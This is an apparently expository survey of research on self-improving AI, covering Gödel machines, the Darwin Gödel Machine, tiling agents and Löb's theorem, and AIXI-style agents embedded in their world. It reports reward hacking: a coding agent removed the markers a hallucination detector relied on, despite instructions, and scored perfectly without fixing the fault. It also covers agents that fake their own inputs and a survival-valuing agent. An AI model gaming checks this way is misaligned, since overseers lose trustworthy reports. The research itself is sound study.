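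Suppose the machine earns a point whenever it correctly predicts whether tomorrow will be wet or dry. Its present rule is to toss a coin, which is right half the time in any climate. A proposed rewrite predicts that tomorrow will be like today. The new rule earns 0.7 points a day if the weather repeats on 70% of days, but nothing if wet and dry days alternate. The machine cannot determine which climate it is in from facts about its hardware.

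The programmer could add an axiom that the weather repeats with a probability of at least 0.6, which makes the proof easy. A weaker axiom would be that it repeats with some fixed but unknown probability, with every value equally likely at the outset. The machine can then use its inputs to estimate that probability. If the weather has repeated 700 times out of a possible 1,000, the chance of another repeat is 701/1002, or almost 0.7, and the machine can prove that the new rule is better. The number comes from observation, but the assumption that the probability stays fixed still comes from the axiom. If the climate changes, the machine will have a valid proof in favour of a harmful rewrite.

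Schmidhuber considers the objection that formal proof makes no sense in an uncertain world. He answers that one can add the standard axioms of probability, and that researchers often prove theorems about learning in uncertain environments. Both points are true, but the axioms of probability only let the machine derive some probabilities from others, so the starting probabilities have to come from the environment axioms. Schmidhuber lists possible choices, from admitting every computable environment to assuming one that is completely predictable. A broader assumption is more likely to be true, but fewer useful theorems will hold in all the worlds it allows.

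A false axiom stated as a certainty can do worse damage, because the machine's theorems become inconsistent once an observation contradicts it. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that predictions with a probability below 1 need not cause such contradictions. He adds that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine would also have to treat claims about itself as only probable.

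Within these limits, the machine can still learn from its environment and act on it. It might prove that an experiment is worth the time and resources it would take, or that it should spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware. Each proof would again depend on axioms about what experiments reveal or how to build a computer.

### Wang's model with a given score

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, replaces the proof with a score. The model has a finite set of programs, and each program only proposes programs from that set, with fixed probabilities. A proposed program replaces the current one if it has a lower score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program.

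In Wang's example there are four programs, and program 1 is the best. Program 2 proposes program 1 three times in four, so it takes 4/3 steps on average to reach it. Program 3 proposes all four with equal probability and takes 8/3 steps on average. Program 4 never proposes program 1, but it often proposes program 2, so it reaches program 1 in about 3.06 steps on average.

Wang simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs, starting from a program that proposes all of them with equal probability. The expected number of steps to reach the best program grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. For the largest sets, pure guessing would take about a million steps on average, while halving the number of better programs remaining at each step would take 20. In the simulated runs, this number fell roughly exponentially. All 100 runs on one of the largest sets reached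 the best program.

The speed depends on the score. Wang calculates it by working backwards from the best program, which must therefore already be known. He acknowledges that this takes longer than searching every program for the best one. The simulation shows that a succession of self-replacing programs can be very fast when every candidate has an exact score and the time needed to calculate the scores isn't counted. Wang suggests rating programs by their performance on design tasks, but does not say how the procedure would behave with a noisy or biased score.

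### Testing instead of proving

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that depends on such imperfect scores. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

Their system starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small Python program around it. The Python program gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Software of this kind is called a scaffold. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the scaffold. Each round has four steps:

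1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts at least ten tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

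Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Agents learned familiar programming techniques, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and picking the best.

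Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. These Polyglot scores come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

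The third row shows how much of the gain depended on recursion. When the starting agent made all the modifications, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make further improvements added another 11, well under half of the total gain. There is also more direct evidence that the agents became better at modifying agents. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the modifications. But almost half of the full system's rewrites destroyed this ability, which the system needs to continue. Schmidhuber's proof requirement is meant to exclude such rewrites.

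The archive makes up for these failures, and without it the system made almost no progress. It also preserves agents that look bad at first. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent. A Gödel machine could accept such a temporary loss if it proved that a larger gain would follow. The Darwin machine cannot predict the gain, so it keeps many candidates and uses computing time to explore them.

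Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. Other transfers were much weaker. The Polyglot agent evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold raised the score only from 32.0% to 33.3%.

The Darwin machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by the productivity of clades, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's value therefore depends on its whole line. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this machine as an approximation to the Gödel machine. Wang's score and Schmidhuber's target theorem similarly value a program by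 what it leads to. Wang could calculate that value exactly because he knew the best program, but a working system has to estimate it from the descendants it has produced so far.

The Darwin machine cannot change its rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, though Schmidhuber's design would let it rewrite them too. Some other systems come closer to his design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that such systems have improved across several domains.

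All these systems keep Schmidhuber's central idea that one program both does the work and rewrites itself. To make this practical, the Darwin machine had to rely heavily on outside sources. Schmidhuber's searcher works through every possible proof technique, whereas the Darwin machine uses a language model trained on human writing to propose plausible changes. Its tests come from problems that human programmers had already solved. This benchmark replaces the environment axioms and carries a similar risk, because good scores predict good work only if the work resembles the benchmark.

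### A perfect score without a cure

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to try to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like the results of a successful test when no test had run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents scored up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for using real tools and not imitating them.

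One agent reached the full 2 points after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even though the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the test, in a lineage that tried methods such as deleting imitated tool calls from the output.

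Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because a proof can rule out mistakes in pursuing a goal but not a mistake in how somebody wrote the goal down. As Schmidhuber points out, a Gödel machine would not swap its utility function for a "bogus" one that promises easy rewards, and neither would the ideal agent in *Model-based Utility Functions*. But the agent that removed the markers had not changed the scoring rule. If a Gödel machine had that score as its utility function, removing the markers could be provably useful.

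### Rewriting the software around a fixed model

How far a system can get by rewriting only its scaffold is the subject of a paper by Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. Suppose that the quality of an agent's work has a score between 0 and 1, and that round t of revision raises it by ηₜ on average. All the gains together cannot exceed the room above the starting score V₀:

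η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.5 cannot gain 0.01 per round for more than 50 rounds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a fixed model also has its own ceiling, which no scaffold it can build will exceed. Below that ceiling, a new scaffold may make further improvements possible. For example, an agent could write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check changes it could not check before. They conclude that improvement with a fixed model must eventually reach a limit but need not slow steadily before then. Safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so they could miss an agent that has become more capable by rewriting its own tools.

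Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is elementary and that the result depends mainly on the assumptions. The ceiling they assume has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's proof that no program can exceed itself, because it includes everything the model could ever achieve with any scaffold it might build. If a scaffold can search a library or run experiments, the ceiling may be far too high to matter in practice.

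Their measurements do show shrinking gains. They gave two Claude models four rounds on each of 55 real software problems. For the stronger model, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But solved problems can't add further gains, and the unsolved ones are harder, so the average would fall even without a ceiling. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed also tended to fall as a session went on. It fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed, so a fixed model need not be the cause.

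Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had to repair even their external check, a scoring program, before they could use it, because it rejected 23 of 50 solutions already known to be correct. Extra copies of an agent can't easily replace a good check either. When 30 agents from one model family attempted the 55 problems, at least half of the agents failed on each of 23 problems, so a majority vote would have been wrong on those.

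Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which they have not run, to test whether scaffolds extend what a fixed model can do. They would give the same model four scaffolds. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search code, and the fourth can write new tools and keep them. If the model solves problems with the later scaffolds that it cannot solve in many attempts with the earlier ones, the scaffolds have extended what it can do.

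With the Darwin machine's simple starting scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0%. With the evolved scaffold, they solved 50.0% and 59.5%, so the starting scaffold had evidently limited both models. We can't tell from these scores whether the evolved scaffold let the models solve new problems or made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. A scaffold's value also depends on the model that uses it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more structured methods with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one.

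## Agents that must trust their successors

An agent that rewrites itself leaves all its later decisions to the new version. A Gödel machine must therefore prove something about what the new version will do, including how it will use its own proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this part of the problem by itself. The agent in the paper builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if the way it makes decisions leads it to approve very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

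This thought experiment leaves out almost all of the environment. In its simplest form, the agent does not misread its surroundings, lose power or make a mistake while building its successor, and it knows the successor's code exactly. It only has to prove that the successor will behave well, but it cannot do this even for an exact copy of itself, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

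### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P. □P is the statement "T has a proof of P". Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so a system that includes basic arithmetic can prove things about its own proofs. Löb's theorem applies to every such system:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T also proves P. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who relies on T would agree that if T proves the conjecture, it is true. But T cannot prove this unless it also proves the conjecture.

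The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence L that states "if L is provable, then P". Gödel showed how to write such sentences.
2. Suppose T has a proof of L. T can verify that proof, so it also proves "L is provable", and together these give P. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption, T proves "if P is provable, then P is true". So T proves "if L is provable, then P".
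4. This last statement is L itself. T has therefore proved L, can verify that proof, and so proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, the claim "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

### Why the agent cannot approve its own copy

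Suppose that a parent and its successor both use T, and that each does nothing unless it finds a proof in T that some action is good. Doing nothing is safe. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it acts only on a proof in T that the action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, the action is good.
3. So whatever the successor does will be good.

By reading its successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is good. The parent must also prove that any action T proves to be good is in fact good, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so in T. T can prove "if T proves that this action is good, then it is good" only for actions that T already proves to be good. To prove this for every action, T would have to prove that every possible action is good, which would make checking pointless.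 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

A parent agent builds a successor largely so that the successor can work out things the parent has not. If the parent knew which action the successor would take, it could look for the proof itself and would not need to trust the successor. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post on attempts to solve the problem, identifies the difficulty as trusting a later self without predicting its specific action.

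This difficulty comes entirely from the logic, so an agent with complete knowledge of its environment would still face it. An agent that leaves its code alone faces it too, because it still relies on its later self to make good decisions.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) starts with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and calls it T₀. T₁ is T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can approve no more successors in this way. An agent that started at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a second would still reach T₀ in about twelve days.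 Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

### The agent that never presses the button

A system can include the axiom that everything it proves is true, but by Löb's theorem such a system is inconsistent. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows without formal logic what can go wrong with this much trust.

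In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when, so pressing it at any time is worth 1 and never pressing it is worth 0. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. It presses unless it can show that waiting is at least as good.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have shown that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If whatever the next version shows is true, the button will get pressed either way. The agent concludes that waiting is as good as pressing, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way and also waits. No version ever presses the button, and the agent gets 0 when it could have had 1 at any time.

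An agent that uses ordinary ZFC cannot prove that whatever its next version proves is true, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any method that lets agents trust their successors more must avoid bringing the paradox back.

The paradox depends partly on a strange environment in which nothing changes and time never ends. If the agent knew that its battery would last exactly 100 steps, the version at step 100 could not leave the button to a later one, so the informal argument for waiting would fail there and the agent would press the button by then. Observation alone helps less, because the agent's argument doesn't depend on its record, even if it can see that the button is still unpressed after a thousand steps. A person who had put off a job a thousand times would have good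 reason to doubt that they would do it tomorrow. To benefit from observing its environment, the agent would need a way of reasoning that treats its past conduct as evidence.

### What the ways round cost

Marcello's Waterfall, named after Marcello Herreshoff, is an attempt to avoid the weakening chain by using an endless sequence of systems in which each can rely on the next. The agent can then keep rewriting itself indefinitely, but it can also keep leaving the button for a later self to press. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, this leads to the procrastination paradox, which a modified version called the Consistency Waterfall avoids.

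Fallenstein proved in 2013 that there is an endless sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, all of which prove only true statements, such that

Tₙ ⊢ "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ is true"

for every φ that makes a checkable claim about every time step. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" is a claim of this kind in a computable environment, because if it is false, there is a definite time at which it fails. "Someone eventually presses the button" is not, because no finite wait can refute it. An agent with these systems can therefore trust its successors never to do a certain harm, but not to get round to doing something good.

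Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise total reward, provided that later rewards count for less and their total is finite. They turn "this action is at least as good as the fallback" into an infinite list of finite checks. Each check adds up the rewards to some cut-off and credits the new action with the highest possible reward afterwards. If the claim is false, some check will fail. Counting later rewards for less also gives the agent a reason not to procrastinate. If pressing the button is worth 1 now, ½ at the next step and ¼ after that, pressing it now is better than any promise to press it later.

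Another approach is model polymorphism, earlier called parametric polymorphism. The agent's system contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified number, and the agent's proofs cannot depend on its value, so parent and successor can use the same system. Someone objected that a long enough chain of agents would find κ to be too small. Another forum post, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, replies that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always approve another like itself. The method also avoids the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented it in HOL, a logic in which computers check proofs, to verify a system that can repeatedly replace itself, including the part that does the replacing. In their work, the trust ultimately rests on an axiom about very large infinite sets that the designers chose to believe.

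Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically remove the procrastination paradox. To avoid the Löbian obstacle, Paul Christiano and others designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

### A successor that is part of the world

Most formal models assume that the agent's future versions will keep choosing the best actions. Fallenstein and Soares instead start with space-time embedded intelligence, a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment determines what program the agent will run at the next step. The agent must predict its future self's behaviour as it would that of any other object in the world. Rewriting its code is then an ordinary action, like moving a robot arm. The model can also represent someone tampering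 with the agent, or an agent that spreads itself over so many computers that no single machine is the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the wider difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

In Fallenstein and Soares's simplified version, the agent makes one observation and takes one action, a, which leaves it with a new policy, π′. The expected utility of the action is

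EU(a) = P(∗) · U∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

The sum covers every observation o′ that the new version might make, each weighted by its probability. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, such as someone pulling out the plug, after which the program no longer determines what happens. U∗ is the expected utility in that case.

The agent can approve the rewrite if it can prove three things. The action must install the new policy, with the consequences that the formula gives. The new version's fallback (what it does when it finds no proof of anything better) must be at least as good as the old version's, allowing for breakdowns. And whatever the new version proves must be true. The first two requirements concern the environment, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to the third.

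Suppose that the old fallback is worth 0.75, the new one is worth 0.80, and a breakdown is worth 0.20. If rewriting carries a 1% risk of a breakdown, the new fallback is worth 0.794 after accounting for that risk, which is still more than the old one. At a risk of 10% it is worth only 0.74, and even an agent with perfect trust in its successor's proofs could not justify the rewrite on this basis. Reducing the risk to zero would not give an agent that trust if it lacked it, so the Löbian obstacle remains even when the model makes the agent part of the world. But the model still assumes that the agent has a formula for how the world works, and the paper leaves aside the separate problem of where a real agent would get those figures.

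Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines also face the obstacle, because they cannot prove their own axioms consistent. The obstacle would affect even the machine with a faster sorting routine, since it has to compare the whole lifetimes of both versions, and either version may accept further rewrites based on later proofs.

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that people cannot predict in detail what a much more intelligent mind would do. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. A weaker player can still predict that the program will win, knowing that it is trying to win and how well it plays. An agent must reason about a more capable successor in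 the same abstract way.

An agent must reason abstractly about its successor for at least two reasons. First, a bounded agent lacks the computing power to run its successor and see what it does. Second, even an agent with unlimited computing power could do this only if it knew what the successor would observe. In a real environment, the successor will make observations that the parent has not made and could not work out through computing power alone.

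### Trusting one's later probabilities

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives a reasoner a weaker kind of trust in itself. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them, and revises these as it computes more. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the idea in terms of betting. A standard argument for the laws of probability is that someone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has done more mathematics can take money from any reasoner with limited computing power. Logical induction therefore requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit, where "easy" depends on how simple the betting strategy is and how much computation it needs.

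Such a reasoner comes to trust its later beliefs. It gives a statement a probability of at least about 90%, conditional on its future self giving that statement a probability above 90%, and the approximation improves the longer it runs. It also becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even when that length grows quickly. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner never proves that its axioms are consistent.

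These results hold in the limit, and Demski and colleagues note that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The results also concern beliefs, not actions. Demski and Martín Soto tried to build a decision procedure on logical induction, but it was not a very good one, and they did not prove that it would approve its successors. One obstacle was that the reasoner has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any moment. A statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements, so the reasoner would have no probability for it.

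### Tiling without proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with agents that maximise expected utility and do not require proofs. In their definition, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The definition also applies between people and AI systems, and covers both whether people would want an AI to be different and whether the AI would be content to let people change it.

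An agent can fail this test for reasons unrelated to proof. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that decides by its current information refuses. If it can foresee this before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, instead takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It pays, and has no reason to rewrite itself.

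It is easy to prove that an updateless agent is content with itself if it chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because such an agent has no later decisions to trust. A more realistic agent decides what to do in each situation as it arises, but this can make it fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red is the better choice, and it may end up with $5. It would then have done better to rewrite itself to make both choices together.

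Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent of this more realistic type will not prefer to modify itself, given several assumptions. The agent must know its own decision procedure and must not fall into traps like the one with the buttons. Each self-modification may change its response to only one situation. The agent must also expect its later choice to be as good as if it already knew which option was best. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They consider this last assumption rather strong, and close to giving up the idea that the agent cannot foresee its successor's choices.

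The theorem also assumes that the environment is "fair", meaning that the utility of a policy may depend on what the agent does but not on how its program works. An environment that penalised agents for being written in C++ instead of Python would be unfair. Without such an assumption, an environment could penalise agents for staying the same. But real environments are routinely unfair in this sense, because a program that makes the same decisions faster and with less electricity does better. The assumption therefore excludes speed, which is one of the main reasons to rewrite a program. This leaves the theorem describing an agent that has no reason to change, which is reassuring about the stability of the agent's goals, but we can learn little from it about self-improvement.

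Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent that has to learn from its environment cannot fully learn whether a permanent self-modification was good. The consequences of the change never end, so the agent never observes all of them.

### Real systems use tests

An obvious objection to this work is that nobody builds AI systems that choose their successors by proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical self-improving systems have dropped such guarantees and rely on statistical estimates and benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example. Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from testing ten candidate successors and keeping the best.

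Fallenstein and Soares concede that reasoning about the physical world through formal logic is unrealistic, but they expect a self-improving AI to use logic when it needs very high confidence about a successor's source code. They also expect similar problems in other frameworks, like those that arose when Christiano used probabilities. More generally, any agent that appoints a more capable successor needs some justification for relying on decisions it cannot foresee, whether it uses proofs, probabilities or tests.

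The strength of this reply depends on how much harm an undetected error does. If each rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, a chain of a thousand rewrites has about a 37% chance of avoiding one. An agent in contact with the world can notice some faults later and go back to an earlier version, as the Darwin machine's archive allows. This works well for a broken editing tool, but badly for a fault that first appears in a situation no test covered and does permanent damage. The objection is therefore right that the Löbian obstacle does not limit what current systems can do, but it leaves open how anyone could justify relying on a long chain of increasingly capable successors.

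Proofs may also be more practical than the objection suggests. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that a person, a search program or a language model should supply each modification with a proof, which a small trusted program then checks. In her main example, the system being modified is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One change lets a number at the start of a list multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker accepts this change because it comes with a proof in Lean that it only adds to what the interpreter could do before. The checker rejects another change, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The system can also modify the rules for accepting changes, but only if a checker one level up approves.

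Amin's proofs avoid the Löbian obstacle because the checker is outside the part that changes, and because they prove much less than that all of a successor's future decisions will be good. *climber*, a related program, applies the same idea to the axioms themselves. A language model proposes new axioms with a certificate that they are sound, and an independent system checks the certificate. The program's logic becomes stronger with each step, whereas the chain from T₇ to T₀ became weaker. Löb's theorem still applies to the independent system, which cannot certify a logic as strong as its own, so the program's progress depends on its designers having supplied a stronger system from the start.

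### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang require only approximate trust in successors, over a limited number of simulated steps, instead of exact proofs about them. Simulating the procrastinating agent for a thousand steps would at least show that the button was still unpressed. They mainly ask what a system must contain to simulate itself in this way. They start from John von Neumann's work on self-copying machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. His self-copying machine consists of a builder and a tape that describes the whole machine.

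Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold". A system above the threshold can recover its own complete code, simulate it for a limited time, evaluate the result and modify the code. They conjecture that only such a system can sustain recursive self-modification without outside help, and they find no evidence that current language models are above the threshold. They say that crossing it would not guarantee improvement, because improvement depends on how the system evaluates and chooses its changes.

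A theorem supports the conjecture. It applies to any finite program that can write anything into any part of itself while leaving the rest unchanged. The program must compute its own changes, which excludes random mutation, and it must receive none of its own code from outside. The proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the program has to output its whole code exactly, so it must be able to produce a complete description of itself. A finite text cannot contain all of itself as a smaller part, so the program must contain a more compact description and machinery for expanding it, much like von Neumann's tape and builder.

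In a remark after the proof, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that no such internal description is necessary if the environment gives the system its own code, for example through a special hardware instruction or an operator who feeds a model its own weights. They add that the modification is then no longer autonomous, because the system depends on something outside it.

Almost every program on an ordinary computer can be in this position. The operating system keeps the program's code in a file, and the program can open that file and change a single line without containing any description of itself. The Darwin machine's agents edited their own code in this way. They depended on outside help, so they were not autonomous in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's sense, but they improved without an internal blueprint.

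## AIXI placed inside the world it acts on

AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is separate from the world it acts on, unlike a program that can open its own file on a disc. Its environment can be anything that a computer program could simulate, from a game of noughts and crosses to a planet full of people, so the model leaves out much less of the world than Mahoney's sealed program or the tiling agents do. But nothing in that environment can change AIXI's computation, copy it or stop it. From 2011 onwards, theorists removed this separation in stages and worked out how the agent would then behave.

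### A formula with no place for the agent

At each time step, AIXI sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It chooses its action at step k by this rule:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over, and the formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum covers every program that would respond to the actions with exactly the observations and rewards in the formula. Each of these programs is a hypothesis about the environment with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), and each extra bit halves that weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step, m. The remaining sums average over what the environment might do, and each max selects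 the best action at that step.

Suppose that pulling a lever has produced a reward ten times. A program in which the lever always produces a reward is shorter than one in which it stops after ten pulls, because the second program must also contain the number ten. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, so it expects the eleventh pull to produce a reward.

AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to lose at most 100 bits of accuracy in total compared with those of any 100-bit program, however long AIXI runs. Its actions have no such general guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant point out that existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume its hypotheses include the true environment.

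The agent does not appear in any of those hypotheses. Each program q takes AIXI's actions as input but cannot contain the process that chose them, because AIXI is uncomputable and every q is an ordinary program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game also simulates the person playing it. A robot running an approximation of AIXI could learn that the rewards stop if it steps under a hydraulic press, but it would expect to go on choosing actions afterwards, as a player can keep pressing buttons after the screen goes blank.

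### Agents that can fake their inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave such an agent control over its own inputs by placing a "delusion box" between it and the rest of the environment. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a small program that the box runs on every observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

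Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but value different things. One wants reward, which arrives as part of its observations. Let P be the probability it gives to having a working box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Making the box show the highest reward, 1, is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if everything goes perfectly in the worlds where there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

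P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs to be about 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. An agent that does well at its task is therefore slower to cheat, but exploration can still make it sure enough to do so.

The goal-seeking agent wants to observe a certain result once, as soon as possible, and each step of delay halves the value. If the result would take ten steps to achieve and one step to fake, the agent will use the box as long as the chance that faking works is above 1 in 512. The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next input correctly, so it uses the box to replace inputs from a complicated world with a sequence it already knows. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it cannot learn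 what is behind the box from inputs it made up itself.

Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use the delusion box. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the coding agent that deleted the markers from its own log had found a simple version of this box.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended, but it does nothing else that people might want. The result also depends on every observation coming from a deterministic program. In a world with true randomness, the static on an untuned television would never become predictable, so this agent would have a reason to keep watching it.

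### Code that the environment can rewrite

Ring and Orseau then stored the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. The agent can also propose a new program for itself as part of each action. The agent is mortal in the sense that a different program may replace it.

For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. This agent can become too cautious to learn. Suppose action 0 deletes its program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent is sure enough of this, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes safe and useful, the agent will not find out.

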